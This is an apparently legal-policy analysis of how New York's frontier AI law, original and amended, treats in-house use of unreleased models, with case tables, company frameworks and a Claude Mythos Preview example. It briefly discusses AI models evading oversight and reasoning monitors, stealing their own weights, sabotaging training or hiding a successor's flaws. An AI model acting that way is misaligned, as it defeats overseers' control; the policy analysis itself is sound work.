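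A partner that tests a model by using it in its business is harder to classify. Suppose a bank runs an unreleased model on real loan applications and reports the model's mistakes to the developer. The bank's purpose is to process loans, while the developer's is to learn about the mistakes. In the sentence, the purpose is tied to making the model available, which the developer does, so the developer's purpose should be the one that counts.

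A developer can always say that it wanted feedback, so a court would have to look at how the arrangement worked. A bank that pays full price and owes the developer no reports is a customer, even if the contract calls it a tester. But the word "primary" means the bank can make some money from a real test without turning it into a deployment. The original text had no such word, so it was less clear how to treat access that served two purposes.

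The purpose can also change. Suppose the bank's trial starts in January, the developer has learned what it needs by March, and the bank keeps its access. If making a model available is a single act, only the purpose in January matters, and the developer never counts as having deployed the model to the bank. If making it available continues for as long as the bank has access, deployment begins when testing is no longer the main reason for keeping that access open. The second reading is better, because under the first a company could launch any product as a test and never publish a transparency report.

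But under the second reading, a developer that notices the change a month later has already missed the deadline, because the report is due before or at the time of deployment. The easiest precaution is to put an end date in the testing agreement.

In one respect the amended definition is broader than the original. Suppose an outside safety group borrows model A to grade another frontier model, B, on its answers in a safety test. The original text exempted this, but the amended exception no longer mentions other frontier models and covers only evaluation of the model the third party receives, which is A. Under a literal reading, the developer has deployed A by lending it for safety work. This was probably an accident of adopting California's wording. The developer would only have to publish a report, but that might be enough to stop a company from lending a model whose existence it wants to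 keep secret.

### The seven cases under both texts

In the seven cases from the original text, A is an unreleased frontier model and B is its successor. The amended text changes the result in three of them. Staff using A to write product code, researchers using A to write B's training code, and A generating B's training data no longer count as deployment, because no outsider gets access to A. The question of how to treat using one model to build another therefore no longer matters for in-house work.

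The result for training data holds even if B learns most of what A can do and is then sold. Customers can use B but not A. If B is a frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report on B to sell it. That report summarises assessments of B's risks, and the Act doesn't require the developer to publish anything about A.

Releasing one version of a model doesn't deploy the others. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may use "helpful-only" versions internally, without the safety filters that public versions typically have. If a company sells the filtered version and keeps the other for its staff, only the filtered version is deployed.

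Some in-house uses of a model affect people who have no access to it. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's statement that the model Grok would read every post and watch every video, over 100 million a day, to match users with content. A company that did this with an unreleased model would influence what millions of people saw. The original text would have counted this as use, and so as deployment. The amended text probably doesn't, because users receive the model's results, not the model itself. If a sister company ran the social network, the question about affiliates would arise again.

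The table adds four cases from this discussion to the original seven.

| What happens | Deployment under the original text? | Deployment under the amended text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff write product code with A | Yes | No, internal use |
| Researchers write B's training code with A | Probably | No, internal use |
| A generates training data for B | Probably | No, internal use |
| A grades B's safety tests in-house | No | No, internal use |
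| The developer runs A in A's own further training | No | No, no third party has access |
| An outside contractor tests A | No | No, if evaluation is the primary purpose |
| A partner company gets access to A for its own work | Yes | Yes |
| An outside contractor writes the developer's software with A | Yes | Depends on whether the contractor is a third party |
| A sister company uses A in its own business | Yes | Probably, unless it counts as part of the developer |
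| An outside safety group uses A to grade B's tests | No | Probably, because the exception covers only evaluating A |
| A chooses what users of the developer's social network see | Yes | Probably not, because users get no access to A |

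## What a developer had to do before deployment, and when

Under the original text, a large developer had to put a safety plan and safeguards in place and record its tests before deploying a frontier model. Section 1421(2) barred it from deploying the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Since a developer's own use counted as deployment, it had to complete these steps for an in-house model before the first use that no exception covered, such as an engineer writing product code with it.

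In the amended text, the only duty tied to deployment is to publish a transparency report. If a company never gives outsiders access to a model, it doesn't have to publish a report for that model.

### The duties in the original text

Section 1421(1), in the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed, required a large developer to do five things before deploying a frontier model:

- Implement a written safety and security protocol.
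- Keep an unredacted copy of it, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.
- Publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. On request, the developer had to show officials the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.
- Record the tests it used to assess the model, with their results, and keep those records for the same period.
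- Implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm".

No official had to approve anything, and there was no waiting period, so a company could have published its protocol and started using the model on the same day. One protocol could cover several models if its testing procedure suited them all, so much of the paperwork for a second model would already have been done. The test records, the safeguards and the judgement about risk still had to be specific to each model.

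The test records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. But the bill didn't prescribe any particular test, as Gluck pointed out in October 2025. It also gave no one a right to see the records. The clause on official access covered only the protocol, so the state would probably have needed an investigation or a lawsuit to get the test results. The records would have been most useful after an accident, when an expert could rerun the tests and judge whether the company should have foreseen it.

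Counting in-house use as deployment also lengthened the retention period. Suppose a company stops selling a model in 2029 but its engineers keep using it to write product code until 2031. The model remains deployed until 2031, so the company has to keep the records until 2036.

The safeguards duty and the ban overlap, because both depend on the phrase "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But when good safeguards aren't enough, a company could meet the duty and still be subject to the ban. Suppose a company limits an in-house model to 50 vetted employees and logs everything they do with it, yet the model is so good at designing pathogens that a serious risk remains. If nobody can suggest a better precaution, the company can argue that its safeguards are appropriate, but the ban would still forbid the company from using the model.

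The attorney general could have enforced the ban before any harm occurred. The ban also applied to every non-exempt use, since each one was a deployment. If a company learned in the third week of use that its model was more dangerous than it had thought, it would have had to add safeguards or stop using the model.

Gluck put the ban under the heading "strict liability", but that label is too strong. Strict liability normally means liability without fault, and whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on what a careful developer could have foreseen, which is a question of fault. The label is partly right because the ban does not require knowledge, whereas the bill's rule on false statements applies only to a developer that makes them "knowingly". A developer could therefore have broken the ban while sincerely believing its model was safe.

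### The transparency report

The amended text replaces these conditions with a disclosure called a transparency report. Cooley notes that the original law has no counterpart to this report, and that the industry often calls such reports model cards.

Section 1421(3), in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish basic facts about a model it deploys, none of them directly about danger. These are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

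A large frontier developer has to add summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its frontier AI framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the public may learn about a model's risks only on launch day. A new report is due when the developer deploys a "substantially modified" version, but the framework that describes how to decide whether a change is substantial is the developer's own. The developer can publish the information in a longer document, such as a system card (a company's account of a model's abilities and safety tests). It can also redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security.

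A developer could report that its assessments had found a serious catastrophic risk and release the model the same day without breaching section 1421(3). But if it had promised in its framework not to release such a model, the release would breach the separate duty to comply with that framework.

It is unclear whether the report has to cover the period before launch, when only staff used the model. The words "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" are broad enough to include an assessment of internal use, because the framework has to address internal use. But the Act has a separate, confidential channel for summaries of internal-use assessments, and it would be strange if it also required developers to publish those summaries. A developer would probably leave the internal-use assessments out of the public report, and the Office may have to say whether it accepts that.

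### Original duties with no successor

| Original duty before deployment | Amended text |
| --- | --- |
| Have a written safety plan in place | Large frontier developers need one whether or not they deploy anything |
| Send the plan to state officials | No duty, but the Office may consider requiring it |
| Show officials a nearly unredacted plan on request | No successor |
| Keep the unredacted plan for the life of the deployment plus five years | Keep redacted information for five years |
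| Keep test records that others could use to replicate the tests | No successor, though large frontier developers publish summaries of their results |
| Implement appropriate safeguards | No general duty, but a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework |
| Don't deploy if the risk is unreasonable | No successor |

The amendments improve coverage of in-house models by requiring a safety plan earlier. Under the original text, a company could train and test a model for a year before it needed a plan. Under the amended text, a large frontier developer needs one as soon as it has begun training a frontier model.

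The loss of the safeguards duty matters, despite the duty's vague wording, because developers choose the mitigations that they must describe in the framework and carry out. Delaney and colleagues note that neither New York nor California sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company can therefore limit its obligations by committing to little, although it must make those commitments public. The legislature wrote in the bill's opening findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings don't create a duty.

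New York may want to restore some of these requirements. In September 2026, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, Newsday, 2026). The amended text does not expressly require one.

One ban in the amended text applies before release. A large frontier developer may not build, run or release a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the Office's costs. This includes in-house models, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could complete it correctly even if the model were very dangerous.

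Cooley also lists whistleblower protections among the provisions that the amendments removed but, like the annual audit, they weren't in the bill that passed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The deadlines in the two versions of the act can be far apart. For example, Anthropic staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April.

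Applying the two texts to Mythos requires assuming that it was a frontier model in the legal sense. Anthropic calls it one, but the public evidence about its training is inconclusive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Mythos having used more.

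The table shows what each text would have required if it had been in force throughout.

| Event | Original text | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small group tests the model for 24 hours | Nothing yet, because evaluation is exempt | No transparency report |
| 24 February: staff start using it in their work | All five duties fall due and the ban applies | No transparency report, but Anthropic's framework governs the use |
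| Outside pilot users try early versions (no published date) | Exempt if this was evaluation | Report due only if evaluation wasn't the primary purpose |
| 7 April: partners get access for cyber defence | A further deployment, to which the ban applies again | Transparency report due by this date |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms the February date and describes the 24-hour test, the company's first of this kind. Staff could use earlier models as soon as a version looked ready. This time, Anthropic kept the model out of tools in which it could act on its own, such as the coding agent Claude Code, while employees ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

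Under the original text, the test would have been exempt as evaluation, but most of the work that followed would not have been. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of the model acting against the company's wishes, says staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, including in research, model training and security. An exception could have covered some of that work, but not ordinary coding. The report also describes the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic", using "deployed" in the same sense as the original text.

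By 24 February, or very soon after, Anthropic would have needed a published protocol and suitable safeguards. It would probably also have needed records of the 24-hour test detailed enough for outsiders to repeat it. Such records are easy enough to keep for an automated test, but part of the work was what Anthropic called "ad-hoc red-teaming", in which specialists improvise attacks and follow up whatever looks promising. Saving the transcripts might have been enough, though a regulator could have asked for more.

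The model also changed during the six weeks staff used it, as Anthropic adjusted the training at several points after seeing how early versions behaved. The Act's original text doesn't specify whether each version counts as a new frontier model with its own deadline. The ban would have applied to whichever version staff were using, so Anthropic would have needed to know that each new version was safe enough, even if it didn't redo all the paperwork.

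The original text's start date suggests that it was in force from 19 to 27 March, and Anthropic's staff were using the model on all eight days. The law would have applied if Anthropic and the model met its thresholds and if the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Even then, Anthropic would not necessarily have broken the ban. The company judged the risk of the model acting against its wishes to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the internal incidents it described were far below the scale of critical harm.

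On 7 April, a small number of partners got access to the model, which was very probably deployment under both texts. Anthropic wrote that the partners maintained important software and that its terms limited them to cybersecurity. They used the model on their own products, for their own benefit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said the model helped it find ways to strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments.

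Under the amended text, the test is the arrangement's primary purpose. Anthropic gave that purpose as cyber defence, though it also called the arrangement a "research preview" and could argue that it was learning from it.

It is harder to tell whether the pilot users were mainly evaluating the model or doing their own work with it. Anthropic says it shared earlier versions with some of them but doesn't say when. It lists their feedback among the evidence for its safety assessment, which suggests evaluation. If they were mainly doing their own work, though, the transparency report would have been due before 7 April.

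The system card, also dated 7 April, would have covered nearly everything in that report. It summarises Anthropic's risk assessments and the role of outside testers, explains that the model is for defensive cybersecurity, and says that it produces only text. It is weakest on languages, because the description of the model calls it multilingual without listing any. New York's law was not yet in force, but California already required a report with the same contents, as Gluck's chart shows.

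### The case for the ban and the case against it

In 2025 the bill's sponsors defended the ban as a rule about launches, and Alex Bores hoped it would stop companies from racing to release models first. A ban that applies to every large developer would help, because a company that waits has less reason to fear that a rival will legally go ahead with an equally dangerous model.

The sponsors didn't press a better argument for the original text, which is that its ban covered risk before release. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. They say internal models and the staff who use them often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release could help competitors. A ban that begins at release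 would never apply to a model that a company withheld for that reason.

The Mythos example also supports the argument. Anthropic admits it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. The 24-hour test missed the most concerning behaviour, partly because it didn't include enough long sessions in which the model worked on its own. A legal ban would have given the company another reason to test for longer before giving the model to most of its staff.

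Jack Clark objected to unclear definitions in the bill, and Hochul wanted more specificity. Neither is known to have singled out the ban, but their complaint fits it well. The bill left the ban's standard undefined, yet a developer faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

Courts would probably have borrowed from negligence law, where judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose using a model in-house for a month carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a billion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $100,000, and a company could reasonably decide that this doesn't justify delaying a major project. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million, and waiting looks much more sensible. Nobody can reliably tell which figure is closer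 for a new model, and Anthropic's "very low" could fit a wide range of probabilities.

Vague standards are common in safety law, and companies operate under them. A carmaker, for example, can consult decades of court decisions about defective brakes. An AI developer in 2026 would have had no such decisions about models used in-house, so the first few cases would have been expensive and hard for either side to predict.

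Anthropic's experience also illustrates a practical objection. The company found the worst behaviour of the early versions only because staff used them for real work while it monitored the results. A company that avoided all such use until it was sure of the risk might never have found the problem. The exception for evaluation would have helped, since a company could give the model to a few people mainly to test it. But Anthropic found that a small test group limited the variety of situations in which it could observe the model.

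On balance, the ban was worth having for models with a serious chance of causing mass deaths, because a cautious employee could have cited even a vague rule. It would have changed little for most in-house use, partly because the state would rarely have known about that use. The original text required a developer to submit its protocol, but not to tell anyone when it started using a new model. Unless the developer reported an incident, the attorney general would have had to find out from an employee or the press.

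## What the written safety plan must say about internal use

Both texts require the largest developers to write a safety plan and publish it, with redactions. The plan in the original text, called the safety and security protocol, did not have to mention internal use, but much of its required content applied to models that a company did not release. The plan in the amended text, called the frontier AI framework, must explicitly cover internal use.

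### The protocol in the original text

Under the definition in section 1420(12) of the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed, the protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm, reasonable cybersecurity and a detailed testing procedure, and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

The cybersecurity clause covered "frontier models within the large developer's control". Because "models" is plural, a company that needed a protocol for one model had to describe its security for every frontier model it held, even one used only by its testers. The clause covered misuse as well as unauthorized access, so it applied to an employee with a valid login who asked an unreleased model for help with a weapon. The protections also had to reduce the risk from "sophisticated actors", which presumably include foreign intelligence services.

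The testing clause required the developer to describe how it would check whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests also had to cover whether that risk would grow if someone misused the model, modified it, ran it with more computing power, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model, or if the model evaded the control of its developer or user.

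Several of these are more likely inside the company than outside it. A developer can use far more computing power on one question than a customer would pay for. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this can raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training would suggest. A developer can also connect a model to the company's own systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* gives the examples of write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs, neither of which a public chatbot has.

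### Testing whether a model could help create another

The test on creating another frontier model is directly relevant to automated AI research, in which models write training code, run experiments and produce data.

Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue model or employee could corrupt training data, evaluations or the AI systems that grade a new model, and that the damage could build up over several generations of models and be difficult to detect. Suppose model A has a hidden flaw because its training went wrong or an insider tampered with it. If A then writes much of the training data for its successor, B, and grades B's answers, B may inherit the flaw and A's grades may hide it.

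A sound model can raise the risk too. If model A lets a company do a year's research in two months, the staff have less time to check each step and may end up with a model B whose abilities nobody has tested properly. A thief who stole A could also use it to build a more dangerous model without any of the original developer's safeguards.

Ordinary safety tests can miss this risk. Model A might be useless for designing a pathogen but still be a good enough engineer to help build another model that could help design one. A developer that tested only for A's direct dangers would conclude that A was safe to use in research.

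Google DeepMind's safety plan, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), shows what such a test could involve. It has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google may judge this partly from its own research progress because, it argues, outsiders are unlikely to try much harder than Google to automate AI research. Other developers have comparable data. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview.

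New York's version of the test was vaguer. Nearly any good coding model helps to create the next one, and the bill didn't specify how much help would count or how a developer should judge whether the risk of critical harm had increased. It also required developers only to describe their testing procedure, and set no pass mark. A bad result would have mattered mainly because of the separate ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk.

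The amended text drops the test and leaves only the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a developer's use of "a frontier model" that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model". Those can be two different models. If using model A to build model B creates a foreseeable and material risk that B will escape control and kill more than 50 people, that is a catastrophic risk from the internal use of A, and the framework has to address it. But the developer would have to think of this risk unprompted, whereas the original text required the developer to look for it.

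### The framework's items on internal use

Section 1421(1) of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, requires a large frontier developer to have a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles ten subjects. The framework must cover the developer's frontier models whether or not it has deployed them, so general subjects such as risk thresholds and mitigations apply to in-house models too. Four of the ten subjects concern internal use more directly.

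Item (d) covers reviewing risk assessments and the adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Act doesn't define "extensively". Suppose 3,000 employees use a new model to draft emails, while five researchers let it run training experiments unattended for a week. Drafting emails is the more natural example of extensive use, but the experiments are much more dangerous.

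Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. A developer could adopt a definition like this in its framework, but it would then have to follow that definition, which may be why a cautious company would prefer to leave the word undefined.

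Item (d) also assumes that somebody makes a decision. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can drift from trying a model to relying on it, without any single moment when internal use begins. The best answer is that the framework has to create such a moment. Anthropic did this with Mythos when it blocked most internal use until research leaders reviewed the results of a 24-hour test.

A review can quickly go out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. They object that the company's own criteria determine whether those changes are large enough to require disclosure. The problem is worse than they suggest for a model that stays in-house, because the criteria, in item (f), concern only the disclosures in the transparency report, which isn't due until the developer deploys the model. The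 company could rebuild the system completely in February without having to publish anything about it.

Item (g) covers the security of "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". "Unreleased" describes the weights, so the item should also protect a commercial model whose weights the company has not released. The item covers insiders, but it is narrower than the cybersecurity clause in the original text, because an employee can misuse a model by prompting it, without modifying or transferring its weights.

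Item (i) requires internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework. The original text required developers to designate senior personnel. That rule was blunter and probably more useful to an employee with a concern about an in-house model, because under the amended text a company can describe committees and procedures without making any individual responsible.

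Item (j), the broadest of the four, covers assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Delaney and colleagues divide the risks of internal use into misbehaviour by the model itself and threats from insiders. The words after "including" describe the first kind, but "including" normally introduces an example, so the item should cover insider threats as well.

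### From reasonable protections to a company's own promises

The original text required the protections in a safety plan to meet an outside standard. They had to be "reasonable" and good enough to reduce the risk of critical harm "appropriately". The amended text requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, but the items on internal use contain no word such as "reasonable" or "adequate" that would let a court reject a weak safeguard.

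Suppose a company's plan lets any of 400 engineers copy the weights of an unreleased model without leaving a record of who did it. The attorney general could have argued under the original text that this wasn't reasonable security. Under the amended text, the company has probably complied if it describes the arrangement in detail and follows it.

Suppose the plan requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, but during an outage one engineer makes a copy without a second approval to get a research cluster running again. Under the original text, the company could have argued that its security was reasonable overall, although the attorney general might have responded that it had failed to "implement" its protocol. Under the amended text, the company has broken its own framework and cannot defend itself by showing that the copy caused no harm.

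The amended approach makes some cases much easier to prove. A court can decide whether two people signed a form more easily than whether a frontier model's security was reasonable, which experts would dispute at length. But the approach also gives lawyers a reason to write plans that companies cannot violate. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The framework says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it is hard to see how OpenAI could violate either statement.

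### Whether a plan with no minimum standard is worth much

Critics of this approach point to the frameworks that companies have published. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differed in how they defined levels of risk, how often they called for evaluations and how far their mitigations went. For example, some provide for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others provide only for pausing its development.

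One would expect that much variation from a law that leaves the content to each company. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to produce safety.

The Act still sets a minimum for what a plan covers, though almost none for how strict it is. A plan that left out internal use, or dismissed it in one sentence, would not describe "in detail" how the company handles the subject, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. New York's wording is also a little stricter than California's. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York requires detail, and "handles" suggests something the company actually does.

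The main defence of the law is that it turns promises into duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as replacing a patchwork of self-regulation with concrete duties and penalties. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited public accountability for a framework's commitments, backed by fines, as one of the benefits. When it later published its own framework, the company argued that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows.

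A developer may weaken its framework whenever it likes, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. Since the deadline runs from the modification, the new version probably applies at once. If so, a company could drop a safeguard, start using a model without it the next day and tell the public almost a month later. Even so, this is better than the original text, which required a developer to publish material changes but set no deadline and required no explanation.

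Public scrutiny has already led to one dispute in California. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The group could make the allegation, whether or not it was right, because the launch was public and OpenAI had announced the risk category.

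An outsider would struggle to make the same complaint about a model that only OpenAI's staff had used. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. The press has less information about internal use, so enforcement there depends mostly on employees. The defence that a framework's promises can be enforced is sound for promises about launches, but much weaker for the parts that matter most for in-house models.

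Companies could make outside scrutiny easier by publishing more precise commitments. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing which internal uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that some of this information could help competitors or help a model evade its safeguards, so they suggest sharing the sensitive parts only with regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Even half of these details would help employees check whether the company follows its own framework.

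### What three developers have published

California's framework requirement is already in force, and its items on internal use cover the same topics as New York's. Companies have responded to California's requirement in different ways.

OpenAI's framework provides limited coverage of internal use. OpenAI applies its processes to models that it has made available to outsiders, but to internal use only "in some cases", and then only for the risk of a model getting around oversight. Item (j) gives that risk as an example, but the framework covers no other risk from internal use. An employee who misused an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would fall outside it, because the model wouldn't be getting around oversight. The phrase "in some cases" also lets OpenAI choose when to apply its processes to the one risk that the framework does cover.

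On the review in item (d), OpenAI states that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The company documents its reasons, drawing on advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. But the framework doesn't specify when this approval must happen, and it doesn't use the word "extensively" or a substitute for it.

Other parts of the document are more useful. It describes encryption, logging and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights, and it provides for screening employees and contractors. It also ranks models by their potential for loss of control, with a middle tier for those that can reliably evade monitoring of their written reasoning. OpenAI could argue that together these passages address insiders and internal use well enough, but the sentence on scope is risky to keep once New York's requirement for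 detail applies.

Google's plan is more specific. Once a model reaches certain levels of ability in AI research, or in stealth and situational awareness, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before "high-risk internal deployments" can begin. For models that reach the stealth level, Google DeepMind also promises periodic assessments that take internal use into account, and extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, if the risk would otherwise be too high.

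"High-risk" is a better trigger than the statute's "extensively", because it would cover the five researchers and their unattended experiments. But if thousands of Google's staff used a model for work the company considered low-risk, this part of the plan would not require a review, even though the internal use would be extensive. Google also does its full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities before the first external deployment. That makes the plan less clear about how Google would know that a model kept in-house had reached one of the levels, though Google may assess models at various stages of development.

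Google addresses misuse by insiders openly but briefly. It monitors the risk but considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now. That judgement is debatable, but it is the kind of assessment item (j) calls for.

The plan is weaker on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, criticises the plan for not identifying who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a deployment. That is a serious omission for item (i).

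Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and an older Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. According to Anthropic's summary, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company protects model weights. Sabotage is a central risk of internal use, so the framework partly addresses item (j). The summary does not describe a review before internal use.

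Whether a commitment appears in the voluntary policy or the compliance framework affects what the state can enforce. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists automated research in fields such as AI development among the thresholds in the voluntary policy, but not among the risks in the compliance framework. That threshold is Anthropic's closest equivalent to New York's abandoned test on creating another model. If Anthropic ignored the threshold, it would probably not breach its duty to comply with its framework, although a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be a violation.

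According to the GovAI post, Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document, which the post's author tentatively welcomes. If Google's Frontier Safety Framework also serves as its legal compliance framework, its thresholds for AI research are binding. OpenAI's compliance framework includes self-improvement under loss of control, but leaves practices that go beyond the law to a separate Preparedness Framework.

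### Redactions and the state's access to the full plan

A company has good reasons to hide parts of its plan for in-house models. The name of an unreleased model may be a trade secret, and a description of how the company monitors its staff could help a disloyal employee avoid detection. Both versions of the Act allow redactions for such reasons, but they differ on who can read the redacted parts.

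| | Original text | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for redacting | Public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, and information that state or federal law protects | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with state or federal law |
| Explaining the redactions | No duty | The developer describes their character and justification, as far as the reasons for redacting allow |
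| Officials' access | The attorney general and the homeland security division could request a copy with only the redactions that federal law required | No right of access |

The duty to explain redactions is an improvement for the public. If a company says that it removed, for cybersecurity reasons, two pages on monitoring its staff, readers at least know that those pages exist.

The amended text is worse for the state because it lets a company hide its safeguards for an in-house model from the attorney general as well as from competitors, unless officials obtain the full plan in an investigation. The original text let companies hide them only from competitors. Without the full plan, officials would have to decide whether a company had complied with promises they couldn't read.

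The Office could fix much of this by requiring developers to send it their frameworks, a rule that section 1429 allows it to consider. The rule would achieve little unless it covered the full text, since the redacted versions will already be on the companies' websites. The Act's wording leaves room to require the full text, because it permits redactions when a developer "publishes" a document, and sending a framework to a regulator in confidence isn't publishing it.

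## The periodic summary of internal-use risk sent to the state

Section 1422(2) of the amended text requires a large frontier developer to send the Office "a summary of any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. New York officials will get these summaries, but they have no right to read the developer's full frontier AI framework.

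The original text did not require such a summary. The protocol that a developer sent to officials described the developer's testing in general, so an official could have read all of it without learning that a particular in-house model existed.

### What the developer has to send

The developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessment and keeps the assessment itself. The Act, in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, doesn't define "summary", and it doesn't require the developer to name the model, describe its safeguards or say how many employees use it. A developer could try filing a single sentence in which it states that it assessed the risk from internal use and found it low.

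If the company had made an assessment and the sentence was true, the attorney general would struggle to win a penalty for it. The attorney general would have a better argument under the Act's rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies to private statements as well as public ones. Suppose the assessment found the risk low only because the model kept failing at tasks longer than a day, and the company expected the next version to manage them. A summary that reported the finding but left out the reason could be misleading. The developer would reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which is a defence under the Act.

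The word "any" makes the summary broader than the public transparency report, which covers only the assessments that a developer makes under its framework. Section 1422(2) has no such limit, so it should cover a memo that a safety team writes outside any formal process about whether an in-house coding agent could sabotage a training run. The next sentence of the clause refers to assessments of "the potential for" catastrophic risk, so an assessment should count even if it concludes that the risk is negligible.

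A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, so a framework that requires little assessment can lead to a summary with little in it. OpenAI's framework applies the company's processes to internal use only "in some cases", and in the other cases there may be no assessment. Another framework might provide for one assessment of internal use each January. If staff started using a much stronger model in March, the company could follow its framework exactly and send the state nothing about that model for ten months.

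The Act doesn't require a developer to tell the Office that it made no assessments in a quarter. If a developer sent nothing, the Office couldn't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or had broken the law. A rule requiring a short statement every quarter would fix this.

A three-month interval can also be too long. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If New York's duty had applied, with filing dates of 1 January and 1 April, the state might have heard about the model five weeks after staff began using it and six days before the announcement. If the filing dates had been in mid-February and mid-May, officials would have learned about the model from the public announcement first.

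The Office also has no express duty to review the summaries, although section 1422(4) requires it to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents.

### How the clause differs from California's

New York took this duty from SB 53 and changed it in a few places.

| | SB 53 | Amended text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who files | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The Office, within New York's Department of Financial Services |
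| Content | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
| Default schedule | Every three months | Every three months |
| Alternative schedule | A reasonable one that the developer specifies in writing | A reasonable one that the developer requests in writing and the Office agrees to |
| Access within the agency | All necessary precautions, and only staff with a specific need to know | All reasonable precautions, and only staff authorized to know |
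| Sharing with other agencies | The sharing clause doesn't list these summaries | At the Office's discretion |
| Public records | Exempt, with a reference to the section that contains the duty | Exempt, with a reference to a different section |

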